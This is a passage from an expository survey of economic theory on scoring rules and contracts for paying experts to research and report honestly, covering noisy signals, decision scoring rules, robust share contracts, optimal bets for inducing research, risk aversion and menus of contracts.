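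The principal can induce any feasible research if no state's signal probabilities are a weighted combination of those in the other states, with negative weights allowed. Any informative signal meets this condition when there are two states, however noisy it is, but a yes-or-no signal can't when there are three. Earlier work showed that a principal who observes the state can induce any feasible research, and Xia extends this result to signals that reveal very little about the state.

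Noise still raises the price if payments cannot go below zero. Suppose there are two states, and the principal wants a correct report to be worth 10 more to the expert than a wrong one in either state. If the principal sees the state, it pays 10 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. If it sees only a signal that points to the true state 70 percent of the time, it can pay only when the report matches the signal. A correct report earns the payment with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, so the payment must be 25 to keep the expected difference at 10. A wrong report then earns 7.5 on average and a correct one 17.5, so the noise adds 7.5 to the expert's expected pay in both states. With a signal that is right 55 percent of the time, the payment would be 100 and the addition 45.

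Xia compares the 70 percent signal with a lopsided one, which points to state 1 half the time when state 1 is true and a fifth of the time when state 2 is true. Neither signal is a degraded version of the other, so each is more useful for some decisions. But basing pay on the 70 percent signal always costs less. Making a correct report worth 10 more than a wrong one adds 7.5 to expected pay in each state with the 70 percent signal, and 11.67 in state 1 and 8.67 in state 2 with the lopsided one. The result depends on the expert being risk-neutral and on her research telling her nothing about the signal except through the state. If she could learn about the signal directly, she might earn more by forecasting early sales and ignoring long-run profits.

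### When the expert recommends an action

In the choice between two versions of a product, payments based on the pilot failed because its result was the same in A and B. The principal will also see how much the version it chooses earns. This is still one number, but it depends on the decision, which changes what the principal can learn.

If the principal asks an expert for a recommendation and a forecast, follows the recommendation, and scores the forecast with a proper rule, the expert may recommend a bad action. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.7 and another is certain to fail. Under the quadratic rule 1 − (x − r)², an honest forecast earns 0.79 on average for the first action and 1 for the second, so she recommends the one that is certain to fail. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) describes the same problem in experiments where a subject answers a multiple-choice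 question and is then paid for stating the probability that her answer was correct. She could do well by choosing an answer she knows to be wrong and reporting a probability of zero.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, call a payment rule proper if the expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected payoff for the principal and forecasting its outcome honestly. They prove that, beyond the recommendation, such a rule can strictly reward the expert only for honestly reporting the action's expected payoff. It cannot strictly reward her for revealing how risky the action is, or how likely a particular outcome is when more than two outcomes are possible.

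Let V(P) be the payment the expert expects when she recommends an action with outcome distribution P and reports P honestly. The rule has to work whatever actions are available, so V can't be lower for an action with a higher expected payoff. A gamble between the best and worst possible payoffs therefore has a V at least as high as P's if its expected payoff is slightly higher, and no higher than P's if its expected payoff is slightly lower. V is convex, by the tangent argument, so it doesn't jump as the gamble's odds change. The gamble and P must therefore have the same V when their expected payoffs are equal. This holds for every P, so V depends only on the expected payoff.

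For the second step, suppose the recommended action pays 50 for certain, but the expert reports a half chance of 50 and a quarter chance each of 0 and 100. Her report is an even mixture of the truth and a coin flip between 0 and 100. All three distributions have an expected payoff of 50, so an honest report of any of them earns the same V. If the mixture were true, reporting it would earn V, which is the average of what that report earns when the sure 50 is true and when the coin flip is true. Neither amount can exceed V, because honesty is always optimal, so both must equal V, and the expert loses nothing by exaggerating the risk.

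The same argument applies to any report that has the correct mean and allows for every outcome that can happen, as long as that mean lies strictly between the worst and best payoffs. The principal can still punish a report that rules out an outcome that then occurs.

### Selling the expert a share

Apart from extreme cases, the payment can therefore depend only on the reported expected payoff r and the realised payoff y. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it must take the form

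s(r, y) = F(r) + f(r)(y − r),

where F is convex and f(r) is its slope at r. This is the rule for eliciting a mean, with the extra condition that f(r) is never negative. If it were, the expert would gain when the principal did badly and would recommend a poor action. When f(r) is positive, she has a strict reason to recommend the best one.

The number f(r) is the expert's share of the principal's payoff, and the rest of the formula is the price she pays for that share. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 100 and F(r) = r²/2000. An expert who expects a payoff of 60 and reports it gets 6 percent of the payoff for a price of 1.8, so she expects to earn 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8. In effect, the principal sells her the project one percentage point at a time, at a price that starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each point. One percent of a project worth 60 is worth 0.6 to her, so she stops buying at 6 percent,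 and the principal can infer her estimate from the share she buys. An action worth only 40 would earn her 0.8, so she recommends the one worth 60. If payments cannot be negative, the principal can add a fixed fee of 5 to cover the expert's largest possible loss.

The principal could also give the expert a fixed share for free. She would still have a strict incentive to recommend the best action, but no incentive to forecast its payoff accurately. Either way, the share solves the problem of the two product versions. If an expert has beliefs of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and no private stake in the choice, she recommends the version that pays in A because her share of it is worth more.

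Shares also have the drawback of rewarding the expert for the value of the action rather than for what she added to the principal's knowledge. If the principal already knew which action was best and that it was worth 60, she would still expect to be paid 1.8. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same problem with several experts, where a rule that strictly rewards honest forecasts pays something even to those whose information turns out to be useless. The principal could get full forecasts for every action by sometimes choosing at random, as in Chen and Kash's rules from the previous section, but it would then sometimes take an action it knows to be bad.

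### How large a share, when the principal doesn't know what she can learn?

A share of the payoff also gives the expert a reason to do research, since better information raises that payoff. To choose the best share, the principal would normally need to know what the expert can find out and at what cost. Several economists have asked what the principal should do without that knowledge.

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* first considers an agent doing ordinary work. The principal knows of one action the agent can take, which produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10. The agent may also have options the principal has never thought of. If the principal pays him a third of output, he can get 30 − 10 = 20 on average from the known action, so he will choose another only if it gives him at least 20. Whatever he chooses, his third of output is therefore worth at least 20 on average, and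 the principal's two thirds are worth at least 40.

By the same reasoning, a share α guarantees the principal (1 − α)(90 − 10/α), which is largest at α = 1/3. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proves that no other form of contract gives a better guarantee. The result assumes that both sides are risk neutral and that payments cannot be negative.

*Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) extends the approach to experts. The principal knows only some of the ways the expert could investigate, and judges a contract by its worst-case profit. Carroll assumes that the true state eventually becomes known, so the principal can calculate what any decision would have earned. It can then pay the expert a share of its payoff plus an amount that depends only on the state. This amount does not affect her incentive to learn, so the principal wants it as low as the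 floor on payments allows.

The best guarantee comes from a variation on this contract. The expert names the best decision overall and the best one from a restricted list. The principal takes the first but pays her a share of what the second would have earned. Suppose her share is a third, and in some state one risky decision would lose 300 while no other would lose more than 100. If the risky decision is on the list, the principal must add 100 in that state to keep her payment from going negative. Leaving it off reduces that to about 33. The principal can still take the risky decision, but that decision's payoff no longer affects the expert's pay.

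A principal that sees only its own realised payoff can't use this contract, because it doesn't know what the listed decision would have earned. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, assume that the principal sees only the outcome of the project it chose and knows nothing about what the expert can learn or at what cost. Worst-case profit doesn't help choose a contract, because in the worst case there is nothing worth learning. They judge contracts by *regret*, the gap between the principal's profit and the surplus it could have had if it had known everything the expert knew about the available research and controlled her choice.

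Suppose good information is worth 20 to the funder from the first section. If the funder offers a share α and the information is free, it pays 20α more than it needed to. If the information costs slightly more than 20α, the adviser won't study, and the funder loses a surplus of almost 20(1 − α). These two losses are 5 and nearly 15 with a quarter share, and both are about 10 with a half share, which has the smallest worst-case loss of any share. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other kind of contract has a smaller worst-case loss. With n experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the payoff, and the principal's regret can be as high as n/(n + 1) of the value of the information. This bound assumes that the experts settle on an equilibrium that is good for the principal.

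A half share is expensive, and it is best only for a principal that knows nothing. A principal that knows the information costs little relative to its value can offer much less. The contract also requires the expert to bear losses. If the project lost the funder 100, the adviser would owe 50, which limited liability rules out. Carroll's contracts satisfy limited liability, but they require the principal to know more about what the expert can do and, in the 2019 version, about the state.

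### Judging decision makers by their results

Sometimes the reward is the job itself rather than money. Voters, for example, choose between a government and an opposition but see only the results of what the government did. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outside observer can tell which of two such rivals is better informed. In each period, a decision maker chooses an option and an adviser recommends one. The observer sees the choice and the recommendation, but only the payoff of the decision maker's option. The observer scores each period and uses the average score to select either the decision maker or the adviser, who both care only about being selected.

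If the decision maker and the adviser choose at the same time, a scoring test can always identify which of them is better informed. With two options, the test adds the realised payoff to the decision maker's score when their choices match and subtracts it when they differ. She therefore tries to match his choice, while he tries to avoid a match. If she knows everything he knows, she can choose at random with odds that make her average score zero whatever he does, and the test counts zero as a win for her. If he knows more, she can't adjust her odds to his information, and he can make her average score negative.

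The test distorts her decisions because, to keep the score at zero, she must choose each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected payoff. If both rivals know that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, she picks the better one only a tenth of the time. The public then gets 1.8 on average, while a coin toss would give it 5. Babichenko proves that no scoring test for two options can both identify the better-informed rival and guarantee more than half of the best achievable payoff. A coin toss guarantees half without any information, since payoffs in the model are always positive.

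If one rival moves after seeing the other's choice, as oppositions usually do, no scoring test works in general. A test does work when the adviser speaks first and the choice is between a safe option and a risky one, as when a funder approves or rejects projects. The observer can then score his advice whenever the decision maker takes the risk, and a better-informed decision maker takes it only when she knows his advice is wrong. If she moves first, the test fails, because an adviser who knows that she was wrong to play safe can't prove it.

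These results depend on both the form of the test and the rivals caring only about winning. A more flexible test could score only periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which become rarer over time, and reward good payoffs in the other periods with a small chance of selection. Babichenko shows that when the rivals choose simultaneously, this test identifies the better-informed one with probability as close to one as the observer likes, and the public loses nothing in the long run.

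The observer would also benefit from asking both rivals to predict the payoff of the option the decision maker chooses, and selecting the rival with the smaller average squared error. Both rivals forecast the same payoff, so an easy prediction helps them equally. When only one expert's forecast is scored, she is tempted to recommend whatever is easiest to predict.

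## Which scoring rule best pays an expert to find things out?

Under any proper rule the expert does best by reporting honestly, but proper rules differ widely in how much they reward her for doing research first. Li and colleagues looked for the rule that rewards research most. In their model the expert and the principal start with the same belief, the prior p. The expert can pay a cost to see a signal, which moves her belief to Q, or skip the research and report the prior. Every payment must lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit reflects limited liability, and the upper limit represents the principal's budget. Without the upper limit, the principal could strengthen any incentive by multiplying the payments.

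As before, G(q) is what an honest expert with belief q expects to earn. Research raises her expected payment by

E[G(Q)] − G(p),

where E is the average over the signals she might see. She does the research if this gap covers her cost. A principal that doesn't know the cost therefore wants the largest possible gap, because it covers the widest range of costs.

### The best rule is a simple bet

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and research moves the expert's belief to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Under the quadratic rule 1 − (x − r)², she expects 0.75 without research and 0.84 with it, a gap of 0.09. If the principal instead lets her bet on success or failure, paying 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, she expects 0.5 without research and 0.8 with it, a gap of 0.3. If the research costs 0.2, she does it under the bet but not under the quadratic rule. To cover that cost with a quadratic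 rule, the principal would have to raise the cap from 1 to 2.22, while the bet would still work with a cap of 0.67.

The bet's expected payment is the larger of q and 1 − q, so its graph is a V with the kink at the prior, 0.5. The gap is a sum over all the beliefs where G bends, with each rise in slope multiplied by a weight that depends on what the research can reveal. In the example, the weight is 0.15 at a belief of 0.5, falls to 0.05 at 0.3 and 0.7, and is zero below 0.2 and above 0.8. The bet gives the largest possible gap, 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, because it puts the entire permitted rise of 2 where the weight is greatest. The quadratic rule gives a smaller gap because it spreads that rise over all beliefs, including those the expert will never hold.

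The weight peaks at the prior whatever the signal, so the kink belongs there for other priors too. The two bets must then be equally attractive at the prior, or the expert would have a favourite before doing any research. If p is below one half, the principal pays 1 for a correct bet on success and p/(1 − p) for a correct bet on failure. Li and colleagues prove that no rule with payments between 0 and 1 has a larger gap than this one, which is

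E[max(Q − p, 0)] / max(p, 1 − p).

The numerator is the average rise in belief, counting a fall as zero. In the funder's problem the prior is 0.4, and good news, which arrives with probability 0.44, raises the belief to about 0.73. The numerator is therefore 0.144, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 0.24. A study that costs 3.6 needs a cap of 3.6/0.24 = 15. The rule pays 15 for correctly predicting success and 10 for correctly predicting failure, the same payments as in the first section for a funder that always learns the state.

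The quadratic rule's gap is always the variance of Q, which is tiny when the research is slightly informative. If research moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.45 or 0.55, the bet has a gap of 0.05 and the quadratic rule has a gap of 0.0025. In general, if the best rule's gap is c, the quadratic rule's can be as small as c². Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, say that the search for better rules began after the quadratic rule, in practice, gave students too little reason to put effort into grading each other's work.

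If the principal needs the expert's exact belief, not just whether it went up or down, it can mix the two rules, for instance by paying nine tenths of the bet's payment plus one tenth of the quadratic rule's. The gap falls only from 0.3 to 0.279, and honesty becomes strictly best, though by a small margin. An expert who misreports by ten points without crossing the prior loses just 0.001.

### What the principal has to know

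To design the bet, the principal needs to know nothing about the distribution of the expert's beliefs except the prior. The quality of the signal affects how large the gap is but not which rule maximises it. Chen and Yu, in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, consider a principal who knows only a set of signals the expert might have and wants the largest gap in the worst case. They show that the same V-shaped rule is optimal if all the possible signals share one prior.

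A mistake about the prior does more damage. For the expert who starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.2 or 0.8, the gap drops from 0.3 to 0.07 if the principal puts the kink at 0.7. With the kink at 0.85, the gap is zero because she bets on failure whatever she learns. Small mistakes do less harm, as Li and colleagues show that an error of ε in the prior lowers the gap by at most 3ε. A principal with many similar past cases can estimate the prior from them.

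Sometimes the principal can't tell which prior an expert has. Suppose it may be 0.3 or 0.7, and research moves her belief up or down by 0.15. A kink at 0.3 gives the first expert a gap of 0.107 and the second a gap of zero. A kink at 0.5 gives both a gap of zero, because research never moves either expert's belief across 0.5. The principal can instead add a third option, a sure payment of 0.7, to the two bets that pay 1. G then has kinks at 0.3 and 0.7, and both experts have a gap of 0.075. No rule guarantees a larger gap, because G's slope can rise by at most 2 in total and the two experts need that rise over different ranges of beliefs.

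Chen and Yu give an efficient algorithm for finding the best rule when the list of possibilities is finite, and a way to approximate it for some infinite sets. The best rule is again a convex function made of straight pieces, usually with several kinks. In their simulations with unknown priors, the V-shaped rule did worst of the rules they tried. The rules from their algorithm did well when the signal was strongly correlated with the state, but the logarithmic rule beat them when the correlation was weak.

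The quadratic and logarithmic rules are easier to justify when the expert can keep refining her forecast indefinitely. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021), an earlier version of the work, derives the rule that maximizes the worst-case reward for one more piece of evidence. Each new piece moves the belief only slightly, so this reward is roughly half the curvature of G at the current belief times the variance of the move. If the principal knows only that the moves are shrinking, the quadratic rule is best because it spreads the curvature evenly. If the evidence consists of tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the variance of each move is proportional to q(1 − q), so a toss changes an extreme belief less than a moderate one. The logarithmic rule offsets this exactly because its curvature is 1/(q(1 − q)). Its optimality depends on a looser constraint, however, because the 2021 model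 limits only the payment an honest expert expects, and the logarithmic rule can impose an unlimited loss after the event.

None of these rules requires the principal to know the expert's cost, because the principal makes the gap as large as its budget allows. It does need to know the cost if it wants a particular amount of research. An expert may have to choose a sample size before seeing any data. According to Liu and Saona, Clemen (2002) studied this case in *Incentive Contracts and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. Suppose the expert will forecast the next toss of a coin, starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and can buy practice tosses at 1 each. Under a quadratic rule multiplied by K, the nth toss raises her expected payment by K/(6(n + 1)(n + 2)). With K = 540, she buys eight tosses. If each toss costs her 2 instead, she buys only five under the same contract.

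The best form of payment also depends on what the expert can choose. Liu and Saona report a result from Wu (2026), *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, on an expert who chooses the precision of her estimate of a continuous quantity. To get the highest precision, the principal should pay the whole budget if the expert's report is close enough to the true value and nothing otherwise.

### Several questions at once

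One piece of research often bears on many questions. A student who reads a classmate's proof carefully may learn whether the base case is missing, whether the induction step works and whether the notation is sound. In such cases, scoring each answer separately and averaging the scores can waste most of the incentive.

Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each with a prior of 0.5, and reading the proof settles one of them, chosen at random. If the principal averages ten separate bets, the reader gains half a point on one bet in ten, which raises her expected payment by 0.05. If the reader may choose which question to bet on, she picks the one she has settled, and her expected payment rises from 0.5 to 1, an increase ten times as large. Li and colleagues show that averaging can lose a factor proportional to the number of questions, even when the answers are independent.

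They also prove that letting the expert choose the question is optimal when the distribution of her beliefs is symmetric around the prior, meaning that every combination of shifts from the prior is as likely as its mirror image. She need only report which question she chose and her estimate for it. Alternatively, she can report an estimate for every question, and the principal scores the one with the highest expected payment under her stated beliefs.

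Without symmetry, the best rule of this kind still achieves at least one eighth of the largest possible gap. The proof combines the distribution with its mirror image around the prior, which loses at most a factor of two. The combined distribution requires a wider range of outcomes, and fitting the payments to that range loses at most another factor of four. As with one question, the principal needs to know only the priors.

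The resulting rule gives a higher reward for findings that were unlikely under the prior. Suppose nine proofs in ten have a valid base case. A grader who is certain that this proof lacks one expects a score 0.5 higher than if she knew only the prior, while a grader who is certain that the base case is valid expects a score only 0.06 higher. A careful grader who finds a rare mistake therefore usually chooses to be scored on it.

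A rule that scores only the expert's average forecast may fail to reward some research. Suppose sales will be 0, 50 or 100, with 0 and 100 equally likely, and research reveals only whether sales will be 50. The expert expects average sales of 50 whatever she finds, so no rule based on that average gives her a reason to do the research. The principal should let her bet on "50" or "not 50". If the two are equally likely at the start, the gap between her expected scores with and without research is 0.5.

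The best rule for scoring an expert's whole belief over a list of possible states is also a bet. In Liu and Saona's description, the principal fixes a number β between 0 and 1, and the expert chooses a payment between 0 and 1 for each state, with an average under the prior of no more than β. She bets on the states whose probability has risen most in proportion to the prior. To choose β, the principal now needs to know what her research can reveal. With four equally likely states, research that identifies the true one calls for β = 0.25, which lets her bet on a single state and gives a gap of 0.75. Research that only rules out one state calls for β = 0.75, which lets her bet on the other three. The gap is then 0.25, compared with 0.08 if β let her bet on only one.

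All of this assumes that the expert either does the research or doesn't. If each question takes separate work, a rule that scores only one answer may lead her to stop as soon as she has one. Hartline and colleagues study a teacher who sets several tasks, each with its own cost. Working on a task reveals the answer with some probability. Otherwise the student can only guess, and is right half the time. For a single task with cost c and success probability π, the cheapest rule that makes the student willing to work pays c/π for "I don't know" and 2c/π for a correct answer, so the teacher needs a budget of at least 2c/π.

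When there are several tasks, the teacher has to divide one grade among them, and finding the best division is computationally hard. Hartline and colleagues show that one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best result. The first adds up the scores for the tasks and caps the total at the maximum grade. It works well when the total is predictable, as when the student succeeds at many tasks, because the cap then rarely matters. The second gives the full grade for results above a threshold and nothing below it.

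The second rule suits tasks that rarely yield an answer. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a one in ten chance of success and each requiring effort equivalent to 0.015 of the grade. Scoring the tasks separately requires 0.3 of the grade per task, so a total grade of 1 covers only three. If one correct answer can earn the whole grade and the student must decide in advance how many tasks to attempt, the tenth task still raises her expected grade by 0.019. That exceeds the effort, so the task is worth attempting. The guarantee also holds, with a different constant, when she works through the tasks one at a time and can stop at any point.

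### One report at the end, or reports along the way

An analyst who searches a company's accounts for a month could report every day instead of once. Li and Libgober (2023) ask in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* whether a contract that uses the timing of reports can make her search longer than a scoring rule applied once at the end. In their model, she incurs a cost in each period she works and may find one piece of evidence, after which there is nothing more to learn. The principal sees neither her effort nor what she finds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the principal wants her to keep looking for as many periods as possible before the deadline.

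Finding nothing is also informative, and this can remove the analyst's incentive to keep searching. Suppose the company is as likely to miss its targets as to meet them, and in each period a search turns up a red flag with probability 0.3 if it will miss them and 0.1 if it will meet them. After five periods without a flag, the analyst puts the chance of a miss at 22 percent. A flag in the sixth period would raise this only to 46 percent. Under the simple bet with its kink at 0.5, which works best at the start, she would now bet that the company will meet its targets whether or not she found a flag, so she has no incentive to continue and stops searching.

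As the analyst's belief changes, the principal can withdraw options, but it can't usefully raise rewards, because she could stop working, wait for the better terms and then pretend to have just found something. Li and Libgober show that a contract can achieve the longest possible search even if the reward for having found nothing can only fall over time. At first that reward pays 1 if the company meets its targets and may also pay something if it misses them. The payment for met targets starts to fall only once the payment for missed targets has reached zero.

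Withdrawing options makes it less attractive to stop late in the search. It also lowers what the analyst can expect from continuing, which weakens her reason to work early on. In three kinds of environment this second effect is enough to make changing terms pointless, and one well-chosen scoring rule at the end keeps her working as long as any contract could:

- Evidence is equally likely to turn up in either state, so finding nothing leaves her belief where it was and she faces the same problem in every period.
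- Any evidence settles the question completely.
- Only one kind of evidence exists, as in the example with red flags.

These conditions involve only the kind of evidence, not its cost or the length of the search. The best single rule differs from the one-shot bet because it has to balance incentives across all the beliefs the expert will pass through. Its incentive doesn't have to be strongest at the prior, and it may include intermediate options that pay something even when her prediction is wrong.

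Having the analyst report during the search can help when evidence may point in either direction without being conclusive and finding nothing also shifts her belief. Suppose she might find encouraging evidence or red flags, and finding nothing is also encouraging. The principal would like to offer generous terms for encouraging evidence found early. But if those terms stay open until the end, an analyst who has grown confident only because she found nothing can stop working and take them. A contract that withdraws the terms after the early periods prevents this. Li and Libgober identify cases where such a contract is necessary, but the search has to be long enough. Over two periods, a single report always does as well.

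A principal that hires a consultant to deliver one report therefore often loses nothing by having no other contact with her. This result applies only to how long she searches. A principal that also cares about how much it pays, or about hearing bad news early, might still want interim reports.

### Experts who dislike risk

A bet that pays everything or nothing exposes the expert to as much risk as the budget allows, so it may not work if she dislikes risk. Liu and Saona (2026) determine whether it still works when her utility from an amount of money z is −e^(−θz), where θ measures her risk aversion and both sides know θ. A rule is proper for her exactly when its payments, converted into utility by this formula, form a proper rule for a risk-neutral expert.

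Which rules are proper generally depends on θ. With two outcomes, only one kind of rule that responds to the report is proper for every θ. It pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't, apart from some freedom in the payments for reports of 0 or 1. An extremely cautious expert considers only the worst payment she might receive, so all reports other than 0 and 1 must have the same worst payment. That leaves two possible bets, one on each outcome. If one had a larger prize, the belief at which she switched between them would depend on θ, so the prizes must be equal, which makes her switch at 0.5.

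This is the bet from the opening example. When the prior is 0.5, it gives the strongest incentive for research whatever the value of θ, but the expert's willingness to do the research still depends on θ. A risk-neutral expert would pay up to 0.3 for research that moves her belief to 0.2 or 0.8. An expert with θ = 0.69, who values an even chance of winning 1 the same as a sure 0.415, would pay up to 0.32, because knowing more makes her less likely to lose. With θ = 5, she values the even chance at only 0.14 and would pay at most 0.18, so she wouldn't do the research if it cost 0.2.

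Raising the cap also helps the principal less than it did with a risk-neutral expert, for whom doubling the cap doubles the gap. If the cap rises from 1 to 10, the most the expert with θ = 0.69 would pay for this research rises from 0.32 to just under 1.32. By Liu and Saona's formula, no cap can raise that amount above 1.32.

For other priors, Liu and Saona show that the strongest rule again has its kink at the prior and depends only on the prior and θ, but one of its bets now pays something even when it loses. With the funder's prior of 0.4 and θ = 0.69, a bet on failure pays 1 if the project fails and nothing if it succeeds, while a bet on success pays 1 if the project succeeds and 0.26 if it fails. Adding the same amount to both bets' payoffs after a failure would not change a risk-neutral expert's incentive to do research, since no report can affect that amount, but it does change a risk-averse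 expert's incentive. The risk-averse expert would pay up to 0.27 for the adviser's study under this rule, but only 0.23 under the 15-to-10 bet, scaled to a cap of 1 and adjusted to keep honesty optimal for her.

A principal who doesn't know θ can't use these rules unless the prior is 0.5. The bet that is proper for everyone has its kink at 0.5, so it gives no reward for research that moves an expert's belief from 0.9 to 0.8 or 1. Paying in chances of a fixed prize, as the binarised rules in the laboratory do, lets the principal put the kink at the prior and keeps honesty optimal whatever the expert's attitude to risk. But whether the research is worth doing for the expert still depends on how much she values the prize, which the principal may not know.

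## When is one scoring rule enough for experts who differ in cost or skill?

An expert usually knows her own costs and abilities before she signs a contract. The principal could therefore offer a menu of scoring rules and ask her to commit to one before she starts work. Different experts might choose different rules, so the principal might learn something about her from her choice. If she chose after finishing her research, the menu would amount to a single rule.

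### Experts who differ only in cost

Suppose two experts can do the same research, which moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. The research costs one expert 0.1 and the other 0.25, and the principal can't tell which is which. The principal uses the V-shaped rule, under which a correct prediction earns a prize K and a wrong one earns nothing. Research raises the chance of a correct prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, so it adds 0.3K to expected pay. The low-cost expert works if K is at least 1/3, and the high-cost expert works if K is at least 5/6.

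The principal would like to offer each expert her own prize, but both would take the larger one. An expert who does the research expects 0.8K minus her cost. Her cost is the same under either prize, so it doesn't affect which she prefers. Both experts also rank any two contracts that lead to this research the same way, because they face the same chances of each payment. Any gain from a menu, such as the gain Li and colleagues report for experts with different costs, must therefore come from contracts that lead the experts to do different research.

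With a prize of 5/6, both experts expect 0.667 in pay. The high-cost expert keeps 0.417 after her costs, the same as she could get by guessing. The low-cost expert keeps 0.567. If the principal had known her cost, it would have offered her a prize of 1/3 and she would have kept 0.167, so her private information is worth 0.4 to her.

The principal can instead offer only the prize of 1/3 and forgo the high-cost expert's research. It would still have to pay her 0.167, the value to her of guessing, to admit that she had learned nothing. If the two experts are equally likely, the larger prize is better for the principal only when the research is worth at least 0.9 to it. When the research is worth between 0.25 and 0.9, the high-cost expert's research is worth more than it costs, but the principal does better without it.

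### Separating experts can waste money

Now suppose the research costs each expert 0.03, but afterward one is right 90 percent of the time and the other only 70 percent. The principal offers a choice between an all-or-nothing contract and a safer one. The table gives the expected pay before costs.

| Contract | Accurate expert | Less accurate expert | Either one, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
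| 0.8 if right, 0.6 if wrong | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The menu separates the experts before they start the research: the accurate expert chooses the all-or-nothing contract, and the less accurate one chooses the safer contract. Both then do the research, since even the less accurate expert gains 0.04 from work that costs her 0.03.

But the principal would do better to withdraw the safer contract. The less accurate expert would then take the other one, her expected pay would fall from 0.74 to 0.70, and her gain from doing the research would rise from 0.04 to 0.20. She would still work even if the principal cut the prize to 0.15.

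*Value of Communication in Agencies* (Reichelstein, 1989) gives conditions under which getting agents to choose as intended from a menu restricts the menu so much that the principal might as well offer one contract. The most general result is in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022). In its model, an agent chooses an effort that the principal can't see, and effort changes the probabilities of different outputs. The agent may have any private information about the cost and effects of each effort. Gottlieb and Moreira prove that the best mechanism offers everyone the same contract if both sides are risk neutral, payments can't be negative, and the probabilities satisfy a condition called *multiplicative separability*. Agents may still respond to that contract with different amounts of effort.

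The condition requires effort to shift probability between outputs in the same proportions for every type. Write P(x | e, θ) for the probability of output x when type θ chooses effort e. For any two efforts e and e′,

P(x | e, θ) − P(x | e′, θ) = [J(e, θ) − J(e′, θ)] · h(x).

J measures how far an effort moves the odds and may differ between types, but h must be the same for all of them. Under a contract that pays w(x) for output x, an agent of any type who raises J by one unit therefore raises her expected pay by the sum of h(x) · w(x) over all outputs. This sum is the contract's *power*, and all types agree on which contract has the most. If the only outputs are success and failure, raising the probability of success lowers the probability of failure by the same amount, so the condition always holds. A contract's power is then its bonus, the extra pay for a success.

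With two outputs, the proof follows the steps of the example. The principal keeps only the contract with the largest bonus. Nobody quits, because payments can't be negative and the least effort costs nothing. An agent who doesn't change her effort earns no more than before, because she could already have chosen this contract. If the larger bonus leads her to succeed more often, the principal also gains, because a success is worth more to it than the bonus. With more outputs, the most powerful contract may encourage effort the principal doesn't want. The principal may then keep the least powerful contract instead, or a scaled-down version of one on the menu.

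An expert's research can change whether her prediction is right but not whether the project succeeds, so the project's success is not an output in Gottlieb and Moreira's sense. If the principal cares about and pays for only the prediction's correctness, there are two outputs, right and wrong, and by their theorem a single prize is best, however much experts differ in cost and accuracy. The theorem no longer applies automatically if the principal distinguishes between kinds of correct prediction, as the funder does when it pays 15 for a correct prediction of success and 10 for one of failure.

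### What the single contract depends on

Menus lose their value because effort is hidden. In one of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, a skilled agent who works succeeds two thirds of the time at a cost of 1, and an unskilled agent who works succeeds one third of the time at a cost of 2/3. If the principal can see effort, it pays the skilled agent 1.5 for a success and the unskilled agent a flat 2/3. On average, each agent's pay exactly covers her cost, and neither wants to switch. If the principal can't see effort, both agents take the flat 2/3 without working.

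Risk neutrality also matters, because a risk-averse agent values low-bonus contracts as insurance. Withdrawing them would strengthen her incentives but expose her to more risk.

The theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing by taking the job and doing the minimum. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Supplement to "Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard"*, show that a menu can be optimal without this assumption, even with two outputs. To see how, suppose two forecasters must give up other work to take the job:

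- The strong forecaster gives up 80. She is right 80 percent of the time without study and 90 percent with it, and study costs her 10.
- The weak forecaster gives up 70. She is right 50 percent of the time without study and 70 percent with it, and study costs her 6.

The principal can offer a choice of two contracts. One pays 100 for a correct forecast and nothing otherwise, and the other pays a guaranteed 48 plus 40 for a correct forecast. The strong forecaster chooses the first and expects 90, while the weak one chooses the second and expects 76. Both study, and each expects to earn just enough to cover her costs. With a single contract, the principal would need a prize of at least 100 to make the strong forecaster study, plus a guaranteed payment of 6 to attract the weak one. The strong forecaster would then expect to earn 6 more than her costs.

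### More than two outcomes

A menu can also help when different agents are good at producing different results. The smallest version of an example by Gottlieb and Moreira has two agents and three levels of sales. An agent who shirks has a one half chance of low sales and a one quarter chance each of medium and high sales. If they work, at a cost of 0.5 each, one agent has a one half chance of medium sales and the other has a one half chance of high sales, with a one quarter chance of each remaining level.

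The principal can offer a menu of contracts by letting each agent name a sales target and paying her 2 for hitting it. An agent who works hits her own target half the time, so the principal pays her 1 on average. A single contract for all agents has to pay 2 for medium sales and 2 for high sales, or one of the agents won't work. Each agent then earns 2 with probability 3/4, which costs the principal 1.5 on average. In the general version of the example, with more sales levels and agents, the cost of the single contract approaches 2, while the menu still costs 1.

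The agent learns nothing while she works, so it makes no difference whether she names her target before or after working. The menu is therefore also a scoring rule, since its payments depend on a report and an outcome. Gottlieb and Moreira use "single contract" to mean a payment schedule without a report, which is narrower than a single scoring rule.

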